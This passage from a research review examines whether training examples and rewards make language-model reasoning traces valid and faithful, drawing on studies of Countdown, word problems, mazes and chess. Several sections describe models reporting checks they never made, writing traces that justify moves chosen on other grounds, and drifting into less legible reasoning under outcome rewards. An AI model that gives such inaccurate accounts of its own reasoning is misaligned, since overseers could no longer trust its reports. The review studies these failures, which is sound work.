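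| Behavior | What it involves | Sample reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a result | "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, which matches the target." |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach that has failed | "30 + 25 is 55, and taking away 3 and 4 still leaves 48. That won't work, so I'll try 30 − 25." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking the problem into smaller steps | "First I'll get a small number out of 30 and 25. Then I'll bring in the 3 and the 4." |
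| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 30, 25 and 3." |

Verification and backtracking matter most for truthful reasoning, because they can remove an error that is already in the trace.

### The same reward with different starting habits

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown using the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen began to write much longer and more accurate responses. It finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama.

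Like other comparisons of released models, this one can't show that pretraining text caused the gap. Qwen's habits may not even come from human writing, since its pretraining data includes synthetic mathematics.

The researchers therefore changed Llama's starting habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that displayed chosen behaviors, briefly fine-tuned Llama on them (they call this priming), and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The results depended on what the traces contained:

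- Behaviors including backtracking: Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's score.
- The same behaviors with wrong solutions: Llama did as well as it did with correct solutions.
- No reasoning: Llama stayed at about 30–35%, whether the traces were empty or filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the real ones.

The placeholder traces rule out the possibility that Llama improved only because longer responses gave it more computation.

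Priming Llama with wrong solutions tests whether the behavior helps even when the example is incorrect. If Llama had needed correct solutions to copy, these traces should have produced a worse model, but they didn't. They probably worked because priming only had to get Llama to try several combinations and compare each with the target. The outcome reward could then favor the attempts that succeeded. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would reason accurately after imitating wrong solutions without such a reward. Experiments with corrupted training traces address that question more directly.

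When the priming traces contained all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined.

Gandhi and colleagues also isolated the effect of content in more general text. They used a larger Qwen model to sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, into a set rich in the four behaviors and a set with almost none. The same model then rewrote both sets in a question-thought-answer format, at 8.3 million tokens each. The researchers continued Llama's pretraining on one set or the other, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Llama reached about Qwen's level with the behavior-rich set but improved little with the other.

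The starting model, the amount of text, its format and the reward were the same, so the difference must come from what the documents contained. This strongly supports the weak version of the data view, at least for success at a number game. It is still unclear which feature of the documents mattered, because pages that show checking may also differ in subject or difficulty. The text was also no longer purely human, because a model had rewritten it. Verification and backtracking were infrequent in a random sample of 200,000 documents from mathematical web text, so an ordinary mix of text may give a model little exposure to them.

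### Procedures and corrections in pretraining text

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which documents a model draws on when it reasons. Retraining a model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

influence of *x* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

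Here *L*(*x*) is the training loss on document *x*, *f* is the log-probability of the model's response, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the training set. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*x*) estimates how the model's parameters would change if the document had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying this term by ∇*f* estimates the resulting change in the response's log-probability.

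Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

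The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. A document that influenced the response to one slope question tended to influence the responses to others, even though the numbers differed. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included explanations of how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top about ten times as often as expected by chance.

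This suggests that a worked example can improve a model's reasoning about problems whose answers appear nowhere in its training text. But the 5 million documents were only a sample, and the full pretraining text may contain rare pages that matter more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple problems, partly because the sample contained the results of many intermediate steps, but the documents containing them were not among the influential ones.

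*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, tested self-correction in models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers used 40 copies of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different points during pretraining. They gave each copy worked solutions with a planted error, followed by the word "Wait". One copy, trained on 198 billion tokens of text, continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

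Across six sets of tasks, the model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model copy and task set. That standard is easy to meet, but accuracy also rose with pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the original source of this ability, although it may make models use it more often.

Correcting their own errors was harder for the models, which did so at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. On grade-school mathematics, how often they acknowledged errors correlated strongly with the amount of pretraining computation (0.75), but their accuracy correlated only weakly with it (0.26). The test used only questions that every copy of a given size had originally answered wrongly, which made improvement difficult. Still, the models seem to have learned to acknowledge errors faster than they learned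 to correct them.

### What each training stage contributes

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but from a narrower selection of text that resembles the later tasks. Zhang and colleagues, whose controlled experiments were described earlier, compared what each of the three stages contributes. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

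On problems within this range, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but didn't increase the share they could solve within 128 attempts. It did increase that share on harder problems when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model occasionally solved. With the same amount of computation, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, which took 15 to 20 operations. Giving most of the computation to mid-training worked best for problems just beyond the pretraining range, while heavy reinforcement learning worked best for the hardest ones.

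In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the whole training process in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then fine-tuned them on synthetic traces and rewarded them for solving puzzles. Each trace was a tree of several possible continuations of the game, with no words. The researchers supplied this format and filled it with moves sampled from a pretrained model. The human games contained moves but no descriptions of anyone's thinking, so the models learned to compare alternatives in writing without any human example of it.

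Models with lower loss at the end of pretraining played better after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as Shen and colleagues used more computation for reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A smaller experiment with a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. These results show that pretraining matters a great deal, but they are only indirect evidence for the data view because the researchers varied the size of the models and the amount of text rather than its composition.

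Shen and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, two other changes became more common:

- A correct move with a probability below 5% rose into the top three.
- A wrong move that the model already preferred became more probable, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

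An accurate reward can therefore make a model more confident in its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes how something similar can happen in mathematics. With GRPO, a hard question has no direct effect on the update if all the sampled responses to it are wrong. Easier questions then drive the changes to the shared parameters, and these changes can make correct responses to the hard question even rarer.

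Researchers tested a small Qwen model on each question 256 times before and after reinforcement learning. Of the questions it had solved one to four times before training, 16.7% had no correct answers afterward. Of those it had solved 65 to 128 times, 83.3% moved into a group with more correct answers.

### Human language after reinforcement learning

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to keep writing like a person. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give an example from OpenAI's GPT-5, whose reasoning included the sentence "Ear illusions." They define language drift as the average, over questions *x*, of

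KL(*P*(·|*x*) ‖ *p*(·|*x*)),

where *P* is the distribution of human traces and answers, *p* is the model's distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward formula in the second section.

Drift from human language provably has no upper limit when training rewards only the final answer. A model's reward can keep rising however far its traces drift, because the reward doesn't depend on them. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because the model must continue to match its examples. The proof concerns what each kind of training permits, so a particular fine-tuned model could still drift further than a particular one trained on rewards.

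Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They suggest that developers may be unable to keep traces readable without losing performance. The proof supports this less than it might appear to, because it doesn't show how much a given limit lowers that reward. The drift needed to reach a higher reward can also occur entirely in the answers, since a model that becomes nearly certain of the right answer counts as moving away from human language even if its traces stay the same.

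To see how much drift happens in practice, they trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, using either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on written solutions. Three other models then read progressively longer parts of each trace, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it would reach. The table compares versions with similar accuracy, and a negative difference means the traces were less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

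| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.01 |

The base models tended to answer a question and then invent another one, so the "before" figure counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is right. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop writing after it answered. Llama and Gemma had to learn something less familiar, and their traces became harder to follow. Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble using each other's traces than fine-tuned models did, which suggests that each run changed the models in a different way.

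Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model can't solve a task with reasoning it already has. This fits the results from Countdown, where another Qwen model began with useful habits that training could strengthen. But three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting ability.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) compared 12 finished reasoning models in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 traces. They gave two weak models progressively longer parts of each trace and measured how often those models solved the problem. More accurate reasoning models tended to produce less helpful traces, although the correlation was weak (−0.39). Adjusting for length barely changed it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its traces were the second least useful to the weak models.

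One clear exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a capable model can write traces that weaker models can use. The study compares different models rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell what caused the differences. For example, a strong model may skip steps simply because it doesn't need them.

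### Checks that change nothing

The main objection to treating these behaviors as signs of truthful reasoning is that a model can write "let me check" without checking anything, just as it can claim to have run code on a laptop it doesn't have. A reasoning trace that reports a check the model never made is unfaithful even if the answer is correct.

A model can also check its work without saying so. During training on Countdown, Qwen first wrote explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until it found the answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model's responses improved after reinforcement learning but contained no more words such as "wait" than before, so counting these words is a poor measure of how carefully a model reasons.

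In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written checks change its answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reasoning passages between consecutive answers left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reasoning after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

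Checks on intermediate results show a similar pattern. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label steps in traces from four models and found that about 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. Both groups also found more reflection on the easiest problems than on the hardest. If the models checked their work because they were unsure of it, they would probably reflect more on the hardest problems.

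A high confirmation rate doesn't prove that the checks are empty, though. If 90% of a model's results are correct, a perfect check should confirm that 90%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 1,704 steps that it had flagged as confabulated, in 314 responses, and tracked the probability of the model's current answer. The answer never changed during these steps, and in 90.1% of them its probability moved by less than 0.001. Empty checks would produce this result, but real checks of correct answers could too. The figures also cover only flagged steps, so they don't show how common empty checks are in general.

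How often a model corrects wrong answers is more informative. Kang and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning them on reasoning traces. When the current answer was wrong, the next one was right only about 4–6% of the time. Some of these problems may have been too hard for the models to solve even if they noticed the error.

The most direct evidence that the checks help comes from removing them. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it fell from 70.8% to 65.0%. So most of the written checks made no difference, but a few improved accuracy, especially on hard problems.

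Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on examples of successful correction would teach models to correct themselves. They built five fine-tuning sets from the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of traces that included a successful correction from zero to 100%. Raising the share made no clear difference. Llama corrected 5.0% of its wrong answers after training with no such traces and 5.3% after training with only such traces. For Qwen, the rate went from 4.1% to 3.6%.

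This seems to conflict with the Countdown results, in which examples of backtracking made a large difference. But all five of Kang's fine-tuning sets contained written checks, whereas the Countdown experiments compared traces that had the behaviors with traces that had none. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, because a model can compare each attempt with the target number. In most mathematics problems the model doesn't know the right answer, so a check has to find the mistake in the reasoning.

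## Does training on correct reasoning traces produce correct reasoning?

Kang and colleagues varied how often their training traces included a successful correction and found little effect. A more drastic test is to replace correct traces with wrong ones while keeping the questions and answers the same. If models learn to solve problems by following the steps in their training traces, training on wrong steps should lead to worse answers, and training on correct steps should lead to correct traces.

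Puduppully and colleagues ran the most controlled version of this test, using the synthetic word problems from the first section. They trained small models from scratch, so the models couldn't have learned to reason from any other text.

### How a program checks a trace

One of the problems concerns a salt marsh with manatees, which have two kinds of organ: ilea (part of the intestine) and salivary glands. It gives four facts:

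- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- The number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each salt marsh.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs the salt marsh has. All numbers wrap around at 23, so 39 becomes 16. The correct trace has five steps.

| Quantity | Name | Calculation | Required inputs |
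|---|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | w | 18 | none |
| Manatees per marsh | A | 3 + w = 21 | w |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Q | A = 21 | A |
| Organs per manatee | m | Q + w = 39, which becomes 16 | Q and w |
| Organs in the marsh | z | A × m = 336, which becomes 14 | A and m |

The last two quantities don't appear in the problem. The model has to ignore the walruses and work out that each manatee's organ count is its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the marsh's total is that count times the number of manatees.

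The checker described in the first section compares each step with the required inputs. A trace fails if its last step contains 21 × 16 = 15, if it uses m before defining it, or if it stops at m without reaching the total for the marsh. It also fails if it calculates m as A + w, even though A and Q are both 21.

### Invalid traces after valid training

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems that took up to 15 operations. In the main experiment, every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues then tested the model on 4,096 problems of each length.

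| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Valid training traces led to valid reasoning on familiar problems, but much less reliably on longer ones. Training for twice as long made little difference.

The 31.6% figure represents 750 traces, none of which contained an arithmetic error. The program couldn't parse 352 of them, for instance because a step used an undefined symbol. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity but the final answer was still correct, usually by luck. The wrong quantity had the same value as the right one in 234 cases, and a later multiplication by zero removed the error in 119. Such luck is common when there are only 23 possible numbers, so the percentage would probably be lower in ordinary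 arithmetic.

The share of valid traces declines more than length alone can explain. One bad step makes a whole trace invalid, so longer traces would fail more often even if the error rate per operation stayed constant. If errors were independent across operations, the share of valid traces would imply an error rate of about 0.08% per operation on 15-operation problems and 3.7% on 23-operation problems. At the lower rate, about 98% of traces for the 23-operation problems would be valid, but only 42% were.

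Still, on the hardest problems, the answer was correct after 94% of valid traces and 32% of invalid ones. A reader could therefore learn a lot about whether an answer was correct by checking every step, but could not infer from a correct answer that the steps were valid.

The exact figures also vary between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe differed by ten points in accuracy on the hardest problems. Tian Ye and colleagues, who designed the problems, reported valid solutions to 76.8% of them, compared with 39.7% in this study.

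The models also copied the style of their training traces. Ye and colleagues had taken the absence of unnecessary steps as a sign that their model planned ahead. But when Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces on 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They also changed some questions to ask for an earlier quantity, such as the number of the manatee's salivary glands instead of the marsh's organs. The original model then sometimes carried on towards the final total, as its training examples always had. A concise trace may therefore reflect the training examples rather than planning.

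### Swapped and shuffled traces

In another experiment, each training question came with a trace from a different problem, followed by the right answer to the original question. One test question said that each bass had 11 of one bone and each shark had the same number of another, then asked how many bones a shark had. The model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, each with the result 0, then correctly answered 11.

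Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the start of each trace. In the 10% version, they shuffled together the tokens in the first 10% of sentences. The shuffled block had to end where a sentence ended, so it covered about 21% of the tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
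| First 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None, answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on swapped or shuffled traces wrote a valid trace. Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped-trace model had almost no ability to solve problems longer than those it was trained on.

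The swapped-trace model's 82% accuracy on familiar problems is less surprising given that the model that wrote no traces did better. Most of the familiar problems are short, and both models solved nearly all those with up to four operations. On problems with 11 operations, the swapped-trace model scored 30%, the model without traces 49% and the model with valid traces 100%. The content of the traces mattered a great deal once problems were too long for the model to solve without them.

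The shuffled traces are a better example of invalid traces that help. With 10% of each trace shuffled, the model matched the original model's accuracy, probably because most of each trace remained readable. It had to work out only the first few quantities without proper written steps, and could then use the intact part of the trace. The model without traces could handle five operations without written steps 98% of the time. Shuffling 30% of the manatee trace would scramble the first two steps but leave the other three intact.

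Puduppully and colleagues studied how valid traces relate to correct answers. They did not measure faithfulness, and they point out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

### Corrupted traces in mazes

Swapped traces did much better in an earlier study of mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm, which always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

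*f* = *g* + *h*,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the start has *g* = 0 and *h* = 1 + 2 = 3. Moving to (1, 4) gives *g* = 1 and *h* = 2. The trace records each cell that the algorithm puts on its list to explore and each one it finishes with. A checker can replay these records and reject a trace that, for example, explores a wall.

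On mazes without loops, a model trained only on answers found a correct path 10.0% of the time. Training on correct traces raised this to 79.9%, but training on swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On mazes that could contain loops, the model found a correct path 56.2% of the time with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped traces. Repeating this second comparison with a different random starting point gave a similar result.

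It isn't clear why irrelevant traces helped so much. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one kind. Extra tokens can also let a model do more computation, whatever their content. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeated filler tokens worked almost as well as real steps on a task whose parts a model could compute in parallel. They think their own swapped traces failed because longer word problems need more sequential calculations, while a new kind of maze changes only the layout of a grid of the same size.

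Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with an outcome reward for correct paths.

| Kind of maze | Training traces | Accuracy before and after | Valid traces among correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% to 89.6% | 97.1% to 98.2% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% to 99.5% | 0% to 0% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% to 89.1% | 81.1% to 43.4% |
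| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% to 98.5% | 0% to 0% |

Reinforcement learning made every model more accurate but did not reliably make its traces more valid. In the third row, validity fell sharply, mainly because most of the additional correct answers came with invalid traces. The model produced a correct path with a valid trace for about 46% of mazes before this training and 39% afterwards. The share of mazes with a correct path but an invalid trace rose from about 11% to 50%.

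The starting data influenced whether reinforcement learning raised or lowered validity. In a smaller experiment on mazes without loops, validity among correct answers rose from 85% to 92% when a quarter of the training traces had been swapped, and fell from 30% to 13% when three quarters had been. This fits the weak version of the data view. But validity also fell for the model in the third row, which had trained only on correct traces, so a clean starting set doesn't always prevent a decline.

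### Wrong traces in pretrained models

Developers often train a smaller model on a large model's traces, which they call distillation. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati tested whether such traces have to be correct. They fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a passage, using traces built with rules so that a program could check them.

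In one example, the passage lists Morus Hasratyan's jobs, and the question asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace identifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the sentence about the museum. An incorrect trace names another relation and quotes an irrelevant sentence, but is still followed by the correct answer.

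| Model and questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, overlapping dates | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, overlapping dates | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlapping dates | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, web searches | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, web searches | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, simple reading tests | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
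| Llama-3.2-1B, simple reading tests | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces worked better than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons, so these results don't show that either is better in general. Training on answers alone worked better than training on correct traces in five of the seven. Many of these questions probably don't need a written trace, so they are a weak test of whether a trace's content matters.

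Correct training traces did make the models better at naming the relation or type of question. On questions about dates, Qwen3-1.7B got this right 47% of the time after training on correct traces and 20% after training on incorrect ones. On web searches, both small models scored higher at quoting the right fact after training on wrong facts, which raises doubts about how well the scoring measures this step.

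Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. Training on the DeepSeek traces gave all but one of the models their highest accuracy, but readers rated these traces worst. On a five-point scale for how well the reasoning explained the answer, the DeepSeek traces scored 3.31, compared with 4.86 for the short, rule-based traces. A developer who chooses traces for accuracy may therefore end up with a model whose reasoning is hard to follow.

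*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that the structure of a long trace was critical to learning. Changing the content of individual steps, by training on wrong solutions or removing words associated with reasoning, made little difference to performance. This agrees with the Countdown experiment, in which priming with wrong solutions worked as well as priming with correct ones. It also agrees with a 2023 prompting study by Boshi Wang and colleagues, cited by Puduppully and colleagues, in which worked examples with wrong steps kept most of their benefit if the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

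A plausible explanation is that a pretrained model can already do the individual steps, and the examples mainly teach it to keep working, try alternatives and check results. A wrong sum in an example wouldn't make it lose the ability to add. But the finding about content is about the model's performance, so it doesn't show that the traces it produces are accurate or valid.

Wrong content sometimes does harm. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Keeping wrong solutions to easy problems in the training data hurt the model, but keeping wrong solutions to hard problems did not, and may even have helped. The paper suggests that errors on hard problems encourage the model to explore. Another possibility is that wrong solutions to hard problems contain more sound steps to learn from than wrong solutions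 to easy ones.

### Chess moves and lines of play

The strongest evidence that the choice of examples can affect faithfulness comes from chess. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of chess data, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. They compared two kinds in particular:

- Best Move: the model sees a position and immediately gives the best move.
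- Best Line: the model gives the next four to six moves by both players, followed by the change in a chess program's evaluation of the position.

Neither kind contains explanations in words. In the main runs, the researchers added smaller amounts of other data, including written reasoning. They used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge the traces. The table shows the results of these runs.

| Measure | Best Move | Best Line |
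|---|---|---|
| Legal moves played after reinforcement learning | 98% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal moves played (0 = worst, 1 = best) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning quality from 1 to 10, before and after | 5.0 to 2.2 | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| Moves named in the trace that were legal, before and after | 48% to 83% | 48% to 88% |

The quality score averages three ratings, including one for faithfulness. After reinforcement learning, the Best Move model often chose a good move that had little to do with its trace. In one case, the trace was about moving the king to f2 and using the rooks, but the model then moved from b2 to b3, which was not in the trace. The Best Line model's moves remained largely consistent with its reasoning.

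Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that predicting whole lines of play taught the model how a game develops, which it could then use in its written reasoning. The Best Move model may have learned to choose a move internally without learning to explain it. If so, its trace was an attempt to justify a move the model had already chosen.

The traces also contained fewer hallucinated moves after reinforcement learning, although the reward didn't cover factual accuracy. This happened even in the Best Move model, whose reasoning became less connected to its moves. A trace that names only a few safe moves would also score well on this measure, so the improvement may partly reflect vaguer reasoning.

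Training on accurate examples did not guarantee accurate traces. The researchers wrote a program that described a chess engine's search in words, with no false statements about the board. After reinforcement learning, a model trained on a mix that included these descriptions named legal moves only 45% of the time, compared with 86% for a model trained on an equally large mix built around Best Move. In a separate test, a model could predict about 71% of the tokens in the descriptions with near certainty after brief training, because most of those tokens belonged to stock phrases. Much of the text therefore taught the model little about chess.

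There are several reasons for caution about the faithfulness result. The judge's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with one expert's and only 0.43 with the other's, and both experts co-wrote the study. All the experiments used a single base model. In smaller runs, the Best Line model's overall reasoning quality also fell, from 4.2 to 2.4, so this kind of data doesn't always prevent the decline. The judge also tested only whether the move agreed with the trace, so a successful rationalization would pass.

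### Reading traces as thoughts

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that people should stop treating these traces as a model's thoughts. They accept that the traces help models find answers, but doubt that the words mean to the model what they mean to a reader. They say a model trained on human text may write "aha" because people write it when they solve problems, without any sudden change in the model's understanding.

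Their alternative is that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. It helps if

*P*(correct answer | question and trace) > *P*(correct answer | question),

and nothing in this condition requires the trace to be readable or true. The swapped maze traces are their best example.

They also reject the idea that a longer trace shows more effort. In the maze study, trace length closely followed how much search A\* needed on familiar mazes (a rank correlation of 0.98), but not on an unfamiliar kind (0.02). When the researchers removed the walls around the start and goal, which made the task trivial, one model solved only 5 of 100 cases and often wrote until it reached its length limit.

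They worry that, in practice, traces lead people to trust answers they shouldn't. They describe a study in which people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. They recommend checking the answer itself.

The argument gives good reasons not to trust a trace just because it sounds human, but it doesn't show that models ignore the meaning of correct traces. The swapped-trace experiments show that a model can learn to succeed with irrelevant text, but a model trained on relevant steps may still use them. Only the models with at least partly readable traces could solve many of the longer word problems. The arithmetic models of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also changed their answers when the researchers edited a written step.

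The studies are not fully independent evidence, because Kambhampati also co-wrote the ones on word problems, mazes and questions about passages.

### From small models to large ones

Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly from their models to the most advanced ones. But they argue that failures under such favorable conditions, with clean data and no reason to conceal anything, are hard to dismiss.

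The main objection is that a model trained from scratch can learn how the words in a trace relate to the problem only from its training examples. If every maze it trains on comes with an irrelevant search, producing one is part of the task. But a model pretrained on human language has already learned what words such as "wall" and "goal" usually mean, and how an explanation relates to its conclusion. Swapped traces conflict with this knowledge, which correct traces can build on.

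In the most direct comparison, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with the A\* traces written out in English. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models trained from scratch. All the models were trained on mazes without loops, and the unfamiliar mazes came from a generator that makes long corridors.

| Training traces | From scratch, familiar | From scratch, unfamiliar | Pretrained, familiar | Pretrained, unfamiliar |
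|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answers only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider the two sets of results largely consistent, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the pretrained model, which began at 1.3% on familiar mazes. But fine-tuning on answers alone improved it just as much. On the unfamiliar mazes in the table, only correct traces improved it further, and every correct answer from the model trained on them came with a valid trace. The success of swapped traces didn't carry over to this larger model.

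The pretrained model's traces also became less valid on less familiar problems. On cave-like mazes with open areas and loops, the pretrained model trained on correct traces found a path 53.4% of the time, and only about a third of those answers had a valid trace. This is one model and one task, and the researchers note that Qwen may have seen maze problems before. Still, it suggests that the small models are more useful for studying how valid reasoning breaks down than for studying whether the content of a trace matters.

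### Which properties trace data can secure

Training on correct traces can produce valid reasoning on problems similar to those in the training set. The word-problem model and the pretrained maze model both wrote almost entirely valid traces on such problems, but neither did so on sufficiently different ones. Reinforcement learning for correct answers also made one maze model's reasoning much less valid. Developers who want valid reasoning on hard problems would need equally hard training examples or a way to check the steps.

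The accuracy of a reasoning trace depends on more than accurate training examples. In the Best Line chess model, the share of legal moves named in the trace rose from 12% to 48% with fine-tuning, then to 88% with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct outcomes can make a trace more accurate when true statements help the model find the answer, but it gives the model no incentive to be accurate in statements that don't affect the result.

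Trace data can influence faithfulness, as the chess study suggests, but cannot guarantee it. As the second section explained, a model can find the answer one way and then copy a correct account of how someone else solved the problem.

None of these experiments measured honesty. A model that learns from false traces might come to represent the false statements as true, or it might learn to write statements it represents as false, as in cases (b) and (c) from the first section.

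## What rewards for answers do to reasoning

The strongest alternative to the data view is that a model learns to reason in whatever way leads to reward. On this account, the model learns many ways to reason from pretraining text, and rewards determine which ones it keeps using. Two copies of a model trained on the same questions but rewarded for opposite answers should then end up arguing for opposite conclusions.

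Preference rewards and outcome rewards could both make a model's reasoning less truthful. A preference reward can reinforce false statements that readers like, and an outcome reward can leave false statements in the trace unpenalized.

### Rewards for what people prefer

Developers usually collect preferences by showing people two responses, A and B, and asking which is better. They then train a second model to give each response a score *r* such that

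*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A)].

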